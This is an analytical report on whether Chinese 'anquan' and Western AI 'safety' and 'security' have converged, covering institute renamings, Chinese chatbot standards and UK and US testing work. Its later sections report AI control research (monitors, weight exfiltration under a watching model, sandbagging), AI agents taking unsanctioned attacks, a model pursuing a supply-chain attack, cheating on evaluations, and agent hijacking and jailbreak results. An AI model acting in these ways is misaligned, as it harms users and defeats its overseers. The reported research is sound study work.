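The British institute's list looks like a small version of the Chinese one. Kyle used "security" to cover biological weapons, state hackers, fraud, images of child abuse, foreign models and the loss of human control over AI. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," he said. He was talking about the country a model comes from, but the sentence also fits his broad use of the word. CAISI's tasks also cover dangers that English speakers might expect different agencies to handle, including chemical weapons, hidden backdoors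 and foreign influence.

Some of the specific dangers are the same. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that version 2.0 of the Chinese framework warns of a "loss of control" over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase means that dangerous knowledge gets into the wrong hands, not that an AI system escapes its operators. The drafters feared that terrorists could get such knowledge from AI systems that look up documents before answering, and they proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. The misuse of AI for weapons is also a central concern of the British and American institutes.

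Most commentators nevertheless thought that the British change narrowed the subject. According to the Center for AI Policy, the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, which the Center compared to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. It pointed out that AI might malfunction in a water system, a power grid or a financial market without any perpetrator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise describes a move from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns, and adds that the new name put civil society's concerns out of scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge decisions.

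The Center's criticism fits the press release better than the speech, in which Kyle named loss of control. The criticism does hold for bias, which is a harm without a perpetrator and which the institute did drop.

Whether "security" became broader depends on the definition one starts from. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, such as hacking, data breaches and tampering with training. They agreed much less about safety, which some took to mean reliable behaviour and others extended to deepfakes and biased decisions. By their definition of security, Kyle broadened the term considerably. He applied it to thieves who use deepfakes to impersonate bank officials, though they are not attacking a model, and to systems that escape human control, which may involve no attacker.

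But Kyle's "security" replaced "safety", which was already a broad term, rather than the experts' "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives the example of the International AI Safety Report, whose definition of safety includes preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes". The British institute had treated weapons, cybercrime and loss of control as safety issues since 2023. If using one word for both accidents and attacks is a move toward anquan, the British had made that move at Bletchley, before anyone proposed a new name.

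In 2025 one broad term, "safety", gave way to another, "security", with a slightly different scope. The change added crime and dropped bias. Dropping bias moved Britain away from Chinese usage, since the Chinese think-tank framework of 2018 had counted biased training data as an anquan problem. In official British usage, "security" is now broader than the term specialists use, a little narrower than the "safety" it replaced, and much narrower than anquan.

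The comparison of institutions is weaker still, because China has not made one institution responsible for all these dangers. DigiChina described the China AI Safety and Development Association as in effect a consortium of eight research bodies. Two newer institutes in Beijing and Shanghai that also work on AI safety were not listed as members. British ministers gave one agency several kinds of work, whereas Chinese officials use the word anquan across many agencies, so the resemblance here is mostly in vocabulary.

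### Resemblance without influence

Neither Kyle nor Lutnick cited Chinese usage as a reason for the new names. It would have been odd for either to mention China as a model, since Kyle called on the democratic world to keep its leadership in AI and Lutnick's department told CAISI to examine the systems of America's adversaries. Officials do not always disclose their reasons, but there is no evidence that any of them had anquan in mind.

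The Center for AI Policy gave a simpler explanation for the British change, tracing it to two trends: the treatment of technology as national power and the spread of "AI safety" to matters such as emotional harm, which had become a partisan subject. In this account, China is a rival that American policymakers fear. Such competition can lead both sides to talk about AI in terms of national strength without either borrowing the other's words.

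Similar wording without influence can still count as convergence, the term biologists use for the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. The claim is then only that the two usages are closer than they were, and it needs a comparison of before and after. The evidence for such a change is reasonable on the place of the state, thin on growth and mixed on scope. Having a single word for safety and security proves very little, because many languages have one. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* also cover both, so an English speaker who stopped distinguishing the two would be moving toward German and Spanish usage as much as toward Chinese.

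Others have argued that the convergence ran in the other direction. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by Alex Colville, describes a growing belief among Western researchers and developers that Chinese views of AI safety are approaching their own. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that Chinese policy documents had begun to include international concerns about existential risk under the ambiguous term *rengong zhineng anquan*. His colleague Scott Singer saw a "surprising consensus" on safeguards in a pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Colville calls this an "imagined convergence", largely because official Chinese standards for AI safety also require companies to control political information. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the two usages may have come closer mainly because anquan took in Western concerns, and the renaming in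 London had little to do with it.

Zhao opens his argument with the British renaming, which he takes as proof that English speakers do not treat safety and security as interchangeable, since the government replaced one word with the other and meant something by it. This is a serious objection to the convergence thesis, because anquan covers both ideas and British ministers had just chosen between them. The usual Chinese translation of both the old and new names is 人工智能安全研究所 (AI Anquan Institute), so it does not show the change.

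## The case that anquan and Western security still mean different things

Zhao's objection is about vocabulary, but officials may use different words and still do the same things, so the case against convergence is stronger when it starts from practice. Chinese and British officials could both speak of "AI security" while their testers look for different faults. Since 2025 it has been fairly easy to check what Chinese testers look for, because regulators have specified which risks a company must test for, how many questions it should ask and what counts as a pass.

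### What Chinese testers look for

On 25 April 2025, ten weeks after Kyle's speech in Munich, Chinese regulators issued a national standard for companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public. It took effect on 1 November. The State Administration for Market Regulation's official English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), translates anquan as "security". A full English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), uses "safety". CSET's translators explained that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

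The drafters came from universities, from companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They wrote mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Their appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and the amount of testing they recommend depends on the group.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
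|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of the socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | None set | 20 |
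| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None set | 20 |

The socialist core values are the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. Most Western companies' content rules would also cover some of the eight risks in that group, such as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The distinctively Chinese items protect the state from speech, including speech that harms the national image or undermines "national unity and social stability".

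Companies have to apply the list from the start of training. Before collecting data from a website or supplier, a company must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains a risk from the first four groups. The company repeats the check after collecting the data. Later, at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. This applies to the model's own output, so a company cannot reach the figure by filtering a bad model's answers. For testing, companies are advised to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

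A model that simply refused to talk about politics would also do badly. Testers need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. The regulators apparently want models that can discuss these subjects acceptably, which takes more control over a model than teaching it to stay silent.

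The rules also require companies to suspend service to people who keep entering illegal or unhealthy content. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes an earlier set of requirements that set the limit at three such entries in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 standard, each company sets and announces its own limit.

Much of the rest would be familiar to a British or American security engineer. Companies must check models for backdoors, fix weaknesses in their code, watch for attempts to steal data, and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it. In these passages CSET's translators switched to "security". The rules for models that run on a user's own phone or computer combine the two senses. Such a device must have an anquan module that checks the model's answers against a list of keywords. The module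 protects readers from the model as well as the model from intruders, whereas an English-speaking engineer might expect a "security module" to do only the second. None of the 31 risks covers a system that escapes its operators' control.

Two companion standards came out on the same day, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which concerns the people who label training examples. CSET had translated a draft of the first as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. In its introduction, CSET said that the drafters' idea of safety and security included people's physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticises Party rule or shows China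 in an unflattering light. The regulators had already issued *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) in February. The titles of all four standards begin with "cybersecurity technology" (网络安全技术), although labelling AI-generated pictures has little to do with cybersecurity in the English sense.

### Speech as a security matter

Wasil and Durgin noticed the difference over speech before either institute changed its name. They collected public statements on advanced AI by officials, scientists and company leaders in both countries, and found shared worries about systems escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly. Only the Chinese material dealt with speech that the Communist Party forbids. Their comparison is rough, because they did not collect statements systematically and left out debates about bias,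 but the 2025 standards support their finding on speech.

In the spring of 2025, Chinese regulators were writing the protection of the state from speech into their AI standards, while Kyle and Lutnick, the ministers in charge of the British and American institutes, were promising that their institutes would stay out of censorship. The list of examples that Kyle sent to Parliament included no political speech.

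The contrast is a little unfair, because it compares a Chinese standard for consumer services with institutes that test advanced models. The nearest British counterpart to the Chinese standard is the Online Safety Act of 2023, under which the media regulator Ofcom makes platforms deal with illegal content. British officials also use "safety" for control over content, and the images of child abuse on Kyle's list are content too. The difference is that British law protects children and the victims of crime, and nothing in it makes it an offence for a chatbot to harm the national image.

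Sample test questions that Alex Colville examined for the China Media Project show how far the standard's political items might reach. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write the questions, which were marketed as a supplement to it. In these samples, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, academic research or public art as "terrorism and extremism", and negative foreign opinion of China as a risk to national security. The samples are not part of the standard, but they probably indicate how some testers would apply it.

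Colville also tested three Chinese chatbots. When he asked in English for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's work on the subject instead. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added government initiatives unprompted. The test consisted of only a few questions to three models. Colville ran it before the standard took effect, so the answers must reflect earlier rules, the companies' own caution or the models' training data. Still, one would expect such answers if companies tested for "undermining national unity" as a fault.

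Colville's most useful finding for the dispute over convergence is that ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge also contributed to the standards. Singer had taken the pledge as a sign of consensus. Colville infers that anquan means the same thing in the pledge as in the standards, with political security first. This doesn't quite follow, since a company can promise to test for catastrophic risks and also filter political speech. But a foreign reader of the pledge cannot tell from the word anquan which of these a company means.

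Colville also notes that the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to manipulate information as a catastrophic risk. On that view, some of what Chinese testers require is itself dangerous. Adding more risks to a shared list would then not reconcile the two usages, because a system could meet the requirements of one by doing what the other is meant to prevent.

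### Words that appear near "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (January 2026), Guo and Zhang tried to measure the difference in official language. They argue that the European Union, the United States and China share a vocabulary but use it to govern different things. A government that sees AI as a threat hands the problem to its existing institutions, which turn it into something they know how to manage. European officials, who are used to certifying goods, treat AI as a product that must qualify for the market. American officials treat it as a system whose performance engineers can improve, sector by sector, and Chinese officials treat it as part of the infrastructure of a stable society.

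To test this, Guo and Zhang gathered official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated fixed phrases such as "high risk" as single units, and used a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms to help divide the Chinese texts into words. A program then moved a window of 15 tokens (single words or joined phrases) along the texts and counted the windows containing each pair of terms.

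They scored the pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. If P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y, the score is

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

The expression in square brackets compares how often the two terms share a window with how often they would by chance. The final division keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means neither ever appears without the other.

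In the Chinese texts, anquan appears in 2,294 windows and "stability" (稳定, *wending*) in 135. The two words appear together in 128 windows, which gives a score of 0.242, the highest of any word paired with anquan. By chance, they would share about 50 windows, based on the total of about 6,200 implied by the published scores and counts.

| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" or anquan | Score | Windows with that word | Windows it shares with "safety" or anquan | Share of all windows with "safety" or anquan (calculated) |
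|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 | 22% |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 | 14% |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 | 37% |

Guo and Zhang read these results as support for their thesis that safety means social order in China, reliable performance under stress in America, and protection from injury in Europe, as it does for machinery or medical devices. Further down the lists, they found "reliability" (0.342) in the American texts and "security" (0.319) in the European ones. In the Chinese texts, "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225) came just behind stability.

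The scores measure which words appear close together more often than chance would predict, not how much officials care about something or whether two words mean the same thing. Guo and Zhang go too far when they conclude that anquan is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order", since by the same reasoning European safety would be synonymous with health. Part of the European score probably comes from the AI Act's repeated use of the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights".

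Compared with the scores in the other two sets of texts, the Chinese score for "stability" understates how closely the word is tied to anquan. Anquan appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, so it is near most words, whatever their meaning. A word as common as "stability" could score no more than about 0.26 even if it never appeared without anquan, and the actual score is close to that limit.

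The American result is the weakest. Because the window moves one token at a time, a single mention of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15, so the leading American finding seems to rest on one mention of the word, and the same is true of "reliability". In the European texts "robustness" shares 141 windows with "safety", about nine times as many as in the American ones, but it ranks low because it also often appears away from "safety". The Chinese result rests on about nine mentions of stability, which is still few, but it agrees with the standards, which list undermining social stability as a risk.

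Guo and Zhang also mapped the links between terms and looked for hubs, the terms connected to other well-connected terms. The European hubs were bureaucratic terms, led by "conformity assessment" (the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules). The American hubs were areas of use such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese hubs were "generation and synthesis", "labelling" and "content", which Guo and Zhang take as evidence that Chinese officials govern AI mainly by controlling the information it produces. All three terms also appear in the Chinese title of the labelling standard. Guo and Zhang do not list all their texts, and one or two documents about labels could account for much of this result.

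Another problem with the comparison is that Guo and Zhang set anquan beside the English word "safety" alone, although anquan also covers security. The Chinese list therefore contains the neighbours of both ideas, while the English lists contain only those of "safety". A fairer test would pool "safety" and "security" in the English texts, which might move threats, adversaries and the nation closer to the top and make the American list look more like the Chinese one.

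The study offers little evidence about a shift in 2025. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on returning to office, before either institute changed its name. The most frequent term in the American texts is "automated system", with 209 mentions, while "safety" has 26 and "security" 25. This is the language of Biden-era policy on civil rights and privacy, not of Lutnick's statement. Guo and Zhang also pool all three years and include no British texts. At best, their counts show how far apart the vocabularies were before the renamings. To find out whether the gap then narrowed, someone would have to run the same counts on British and American texts from before and after the changes.

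Guo and Zhang argue that officials can read each other's documents and agree on the words, but that the words set off different procedures in each place, which no technical adjustment can bring into line. They call this "structural incommensurability". They distinguish it from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's claim that scientists with different paradigms see different worlds, because they accept that policymakers understand one another. The word counts cannot support so strong a conclusion. Two governments may use a word for different ranges of things that still overlap. A Chinese company that checks its model for backdoors and a CAISI scientist who does the same are looking for the same fault, whatever else their employers mean by security. Guo and Zhang concede that policy texts record an ideal and that officials may act differently, and they recommend case studies to find out.

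### Anbao as a second word

Zhao approaches the difference as an engineer and does not discuss censorship. His glossary defines AI security mainly as the ability of models, data and systems to withstand threats, misuse and attacks, and he wants Chinese engineers to adopt this sense of the word. He opens with the British renaming, which shows that "safety" and "security" have different associations in English. It does not show that British ministers use the words as engineers do, because Kyle's "security" included fraud and loss of control, neither of which fits Zhao's definition.

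Under his proposal of 15 May 2026, technical writers would keep anquan for safety alone and use anbao for security. Chinese computer scientists already have terms for information security and cybersecurity, but he argues that these two do not cover security in general. He considered other words, but anfang (安防) suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and a word based on confidentiality would leave out attacks that alter data or shut a system down. Anbao already means protective security in diplomacy, as in the liaison arrangement between China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there. It also combines easily with other words, so AI security becomes 人工智能安保.

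Zhao answers three objections:

- **The old usage is too entrenched to change.** He considers this the strongest objection, because laws, standards, textbooks and the names of university subjects all use anquan for security. He does not ask anyone to rename them. Authors of new papers and textbooks could give the official name and add his term beside it. He also turns the objection around, arguing that the ambiguity has become urgent because it is getting into requirement templates, review checklists and databases, where nobody is present to explain the context.
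- **Anbao doesn't sound like a computing term.** To most Chinese readers it suggests guards and public order. Zhao replies that "firewall" came from building and "sandbox" from children's play. He thinks the public flavour of the word is useful, because security involves more than cryptography and hunting for software flaws.
- **Safety and security are intertwined.** Zhao agrees, but says that doctors also distinguish causes from symptoms although the two are connected. Engineers can study how an attack undermines a safety argument only if they have a name for each.

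Zhao's reply to the third objection is convincing for engineers. With anbao, the phrase once rendered as "anquan-informed anquan" becomes 安保知情安全, which a Chinese reader can follow. His reply to the first is honest, but he concedes a lot in it. He tells writers to leave the official titles of laws, standards and institutions unchanged and to tolerate the old usage in public communication, so the documents in which anquan has its political meaning would stay as they are. He also accepts that anbao may not catch on, and says it will disappear if it doesn't save people trouble.

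Even if Zhao's distinction between safety and security were fully adopted, the Chinese content rules would stay the same. A chatbot can produce a separatist slogan without being attacked, which suggests a safety problem. But the slogan is considered a danger to the state, which suggests a security problem, and the regulators chose "security" for their English title. Zhao's glossary has no entry for this kind of content. His distinction would divide anquan into safety and security as English speakers understand them, but the Chinese standards also protect a political order from what people read, which does not fit neatly into either category.

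### The institute's new name in Chinese

The British institute's new name prompted Zhao's article, but his Chinese text leaves both the old and new names in English. It does translate the name of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, using anquan. He had good reason to leave the institute's names in English, since the usual Chinese name is the same for both. With anbao, his word for security, the new name would be 人工智能安保研究所. That would show the change but exaggerate it, because anbao does not cover the institute's work on loss of control.

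It is unclear whether the state news agency Xinhua or other official media have settled on a separate Chinese name for the renamed institute, so their usage doesn't support either side. A Chinese journalist who wants readers to notice the change has to print the English words or explain them.

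## The case that the names changed and the work did not

The usual Chinese name of the British institute did not change in 2025, and Kyle said that the institute's work would not change either. He made this promise in the UK government's press release on the day he announced the new name, before anyone could test it. By the autumn of 2026 the institute and CAISI had worked under their new names for twenty and sixteen months respectively, long enough to compare their work before and after the change.

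Adam Beaumont, the British institute's director at the end of 2025, did not quite agree with Kyle. He wrote in the AI Security Institute's review of that year that the staff had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The institute's staffing, budget and publications are better evidence of whether its work changed than either remark.

### Staff, money and tests in Britain

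The institute, which kept its initials and now calls itself UK AISI, has grown a good deal. Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers and wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

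The AI Security Institute says its funding is now £66 million per financial year, which is hard to compare with the initial £100 million of 2023. Still, ministers did not use the new name as a pretext for cuts.

| | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 30 by May 2024 | More than 100 |
| Funding | About £100 million to start | £66 million a year |
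| Subjects of research | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, autonomous systems, influence on people | The same, plus crime and society's resilience |
| Largest research grants | £200,000 | £1 million |
| Loss of control | Early tests of autonomous systems, plans for safety arguments about future models | Tests for misalignment, separate control and alignment teams, a grant fund |
| Example of a joint test with the Americans | OpenAI's o1, before release | Kimi K3, a Chinese model |

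Several of the same people are still in charge. Hogarth still chairs the institute, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who joined in early 2024 to lead work on AI's effects on society, is still a research director. The institute's place in government has changed more. In the summer of 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, disbanded DSIT, and a minister told the House of Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The current director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to a prime minister.

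The subjects of the tests also stayed much the same. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute, under its old name, tested publicly available models for their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, how well their safeguards worked, and what they could do on their own. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science that could help or harm, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and influence on people. Work on safeguards continued under a separate heading.

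Ministers also describe the results as if the work had been continuous. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, which draws on two years of testing in cyber, chemistry, biology and other areas. The institute's researchers could hardly have traced trends over those two years if they had changed what they measured halfway through. They also kept using and developing Inspect, the testing software that the institute released in April 2024 and that Chinese researchers use too.

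Crime is the clearest addition. For one of the first tests, UK AISI's researchers worked with other government bodies to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests to make a larger set, put them to several models, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The test measured whether a model would comply, not whether its help would be useful to a criminal. The researchers also acknowledged that it covered only text and single exchanges. They have since published a way of measuring how far models assist with fraud and cybercrime, and an approach to images of child sexual abuse.

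The removal of bias is the clearest loss on paper, but it matters less in practice. Judging by titles and summaries, none of the posts on UK AISI's blog from before the renaming is about bias. Kyle removed a subject that the institute had planned to study but on which it had apparently published little or nothing. Researchers have still studied political topics despite the instruction to avoid freedom of speech. In September 2025 they published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, and in December a paper in *Science* on how AI models persuade people.

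The UK AISI agenda also partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's fear that the institute would study only harms with a perpetrator. Its section on societal resilience, which staff described as new for 2025, includes plans to study infrastructure that comes to depend on AI and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. These were only plans, and the institute has published much less on them than on cyberattacks.

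### Misalignment research under the new name

Loss of control remained part of UK AISI's work after the renaming. Within a month, the institute advertised in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* for researchers to join its Control and Alignment teams, whose stated purpose was to counter loss of control.

The control team assumes that a model may be working against its operators and designs safeguards meant to hold even then. For example, a second model might monitor the first and pass anything suspicious to a person. To test a safeguard, a red team (colleagues who play the attacker) has a stand-in model behave as a misaligned one might. The alignment team tries to make models that would not attempt sabotage. UK AISI wanted both teams because its researchers thought control would become unreliable once models were too capable for human checkers to follow.

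The 2025 agenda describes how researchers at UK AISI, now a "security" institute, used fault trees, a method from classical safety engineering, to find the ways control could fail. Nuclear and aviation engineers use fault trees to trace an accident back to the failures that could combine to cause it. The researchers then broke each dangerous ability into smaller ones that they could test separately. A set of 50 tasks tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out a model's weights while doing legitimate work, without alerting a second model that was watching.

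They were particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test or hides what it would do outside one. They planned tests for three versions of it, in which a model might misbehave too rarely for a small test to catch, behave well until it saw evidence that the date was later than any pre-release test, or recognize that it was being tested and underperform on purpose.

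These tests mostly measure what a model can do. UK AISI also planned to measure what models tend to do, which is closer to misalignment. Its researchers wanted to look for self-preservation, attempts to get round controls, and direct attempts to cause catastrophe. They admitted they would need new methods to catch dangerous but very rare behaviour.

Much of this work has since appeared. By a rough count of titles and summaries, at least 15 posts on UK AISI's blog since February 2025 deal mainly with models that act against their operators' wishes, or with ways to control them. In November 2025 the institute reported alignment tests on three versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of them not yet public. In April 2026 it published an update on whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Its testers reported in July that they had found cheating in all their cyber capability evaluations, and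 in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

The most serious case occurred during a routine cyber evaluation that UK AISI ran in 2026, when AI agents took what the institute called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report and described improvements to the security of its test environment. On 23 October it published a further study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The study's title calls the episode an alignment failure. The institute was testing for misuse, but the harm came from a model doing something nobody had asked it to do.

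Kyle's promise was therefore inaccurate, though not in the way his critics feared, because the institute has done much more on misalignment since the renaming than before it. The new name probably had little to do with the increase. Hogarth had recruited Geoffrey Irving, who led a team on alignment at Google DeepMind, a year before Kyle spoke, and by August 2024 the institute was planning safety cases about loss of control. Models have also become much better at acting on their own, which gives researchers more misbehaviour to study.

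The staff have adapted their wording to the new name. In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI's Alignment Team described its subject as risks "to safety and security" from systems that are not under human control. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, written for grant applicants, covers how to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten "our collective security". A researcher from an older alignment programme would recognise this problem, but perhaps not the use of "collective security" to describe it.

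### The Alignment Project

The grants come from the Alignment Project, an international fund that the institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, two British research funders, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia.

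More than 800 people or teams applied, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped the applicants improve them. Outside reviewers and a board then chose 60. If all of the £27 million went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

UK AISI described three of the projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
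- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They ask, for example, how a system's behaviour changes when its designers decide what it will remember and what it must forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Current methods can produce good models, but nobody can say in advance which of the many possible solutions training will reach.

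None of these looks like security work as engineers use the term, because none involves an attacker. The fund is the best evidence that the British programme kept working on misalignment after the renaming.

One reason for caution is that some of the money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. Khlaaf's worry about evaluators who are also partners applies here, although a grant to a Stanford physicist is quite different from a favourable test result. Another is that the fund may not last. In February 2026 the institute promised a new round for that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, as it stood in August, said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The institute expected to offer other academic grants and gave no reason for the change. The move out of DSIT, a shortage of partners or a decision to digest the first 60 projects could each explain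 it.

### The statement with Germany

On 30 June 2026 the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI "safety and security", which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces in full in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. They promise to share good practice in evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange staff expertise. The British side is the AI Security Institute and its department. The German side includes the German AI Safety and Security Institute, which Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*.

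The text uses both "safety" and "security" throughout, though not always together. It opens with "new risks to our security" and then calls for companies to develop advanced AI "safely and securely". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, welcomed the growing number of public institutions dedicated to "AI security", although his own country's institute has both words in its English name. The German word *Sicherheit* covers both ideas, so German officials used both English words in the name.

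A month earlier Britain had signed a memorandum with Australia that the Australian Government (2026) also describes as covering "AI safety and security". It provides for joint research and for sharing information on how to test AI systems. Less than 18 months after Kyle dropped "safety" from the institute's name, British officials were using the word again with foreign partners, and DSIT called the institute's work "AI safety and security research" in its last annual report. This supports the view that the change of name was partly presentation. But neither the German statement nor the published summary of the Australian memorandum mentions misalignment or loss of control, so they are better evidence of British vocabulary than of British research.

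### CAISI and its partners

In Washington the strongest evidence of continuity is the testing arrangements. Joint tests with the British date back to an agreement that both governments announced in April 2024 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Late that year the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By June 2026 CAISI had arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). All are voluntary, as the earlier arrangements were.

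The American institute's link with the security agencies also predates its new name. On 20 November 2024, under Biden, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories and the National Security Agency took part through their parent departments. The taskforce was to run joint tests on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Its stated aims included keeping America's lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American inventions.

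The American "safety" institute was already leading national security tests and describing foreign adversaries as a danger seven months before Lutnick renamed it. The renamed institute, CAISI, kept the taskforce, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which saw the same mission under a new name, was right about this part of the work.

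### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's published evaluations have a different emphasis. On 30 September 2025 it released a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, the Chinese company Kyle had cited in Munich. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that summer, had directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

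The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user, such as a web page or an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and passed on users' passwords. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique,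 R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

CAISI's testers also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Chinese testers check political answers too, but they look for ones that harm the Party's account of the country. Lutnick had promised to keep censorship out of national security, but his department now treated a model's political answers as a national security matter. The resemblance to the Chinese standard is limited, because CAISI published a finding and did not require anyone to change a model. Still, this is one of the few cases since 2025 in which an American body's testing, and not only its language, has moved closer to anquan.

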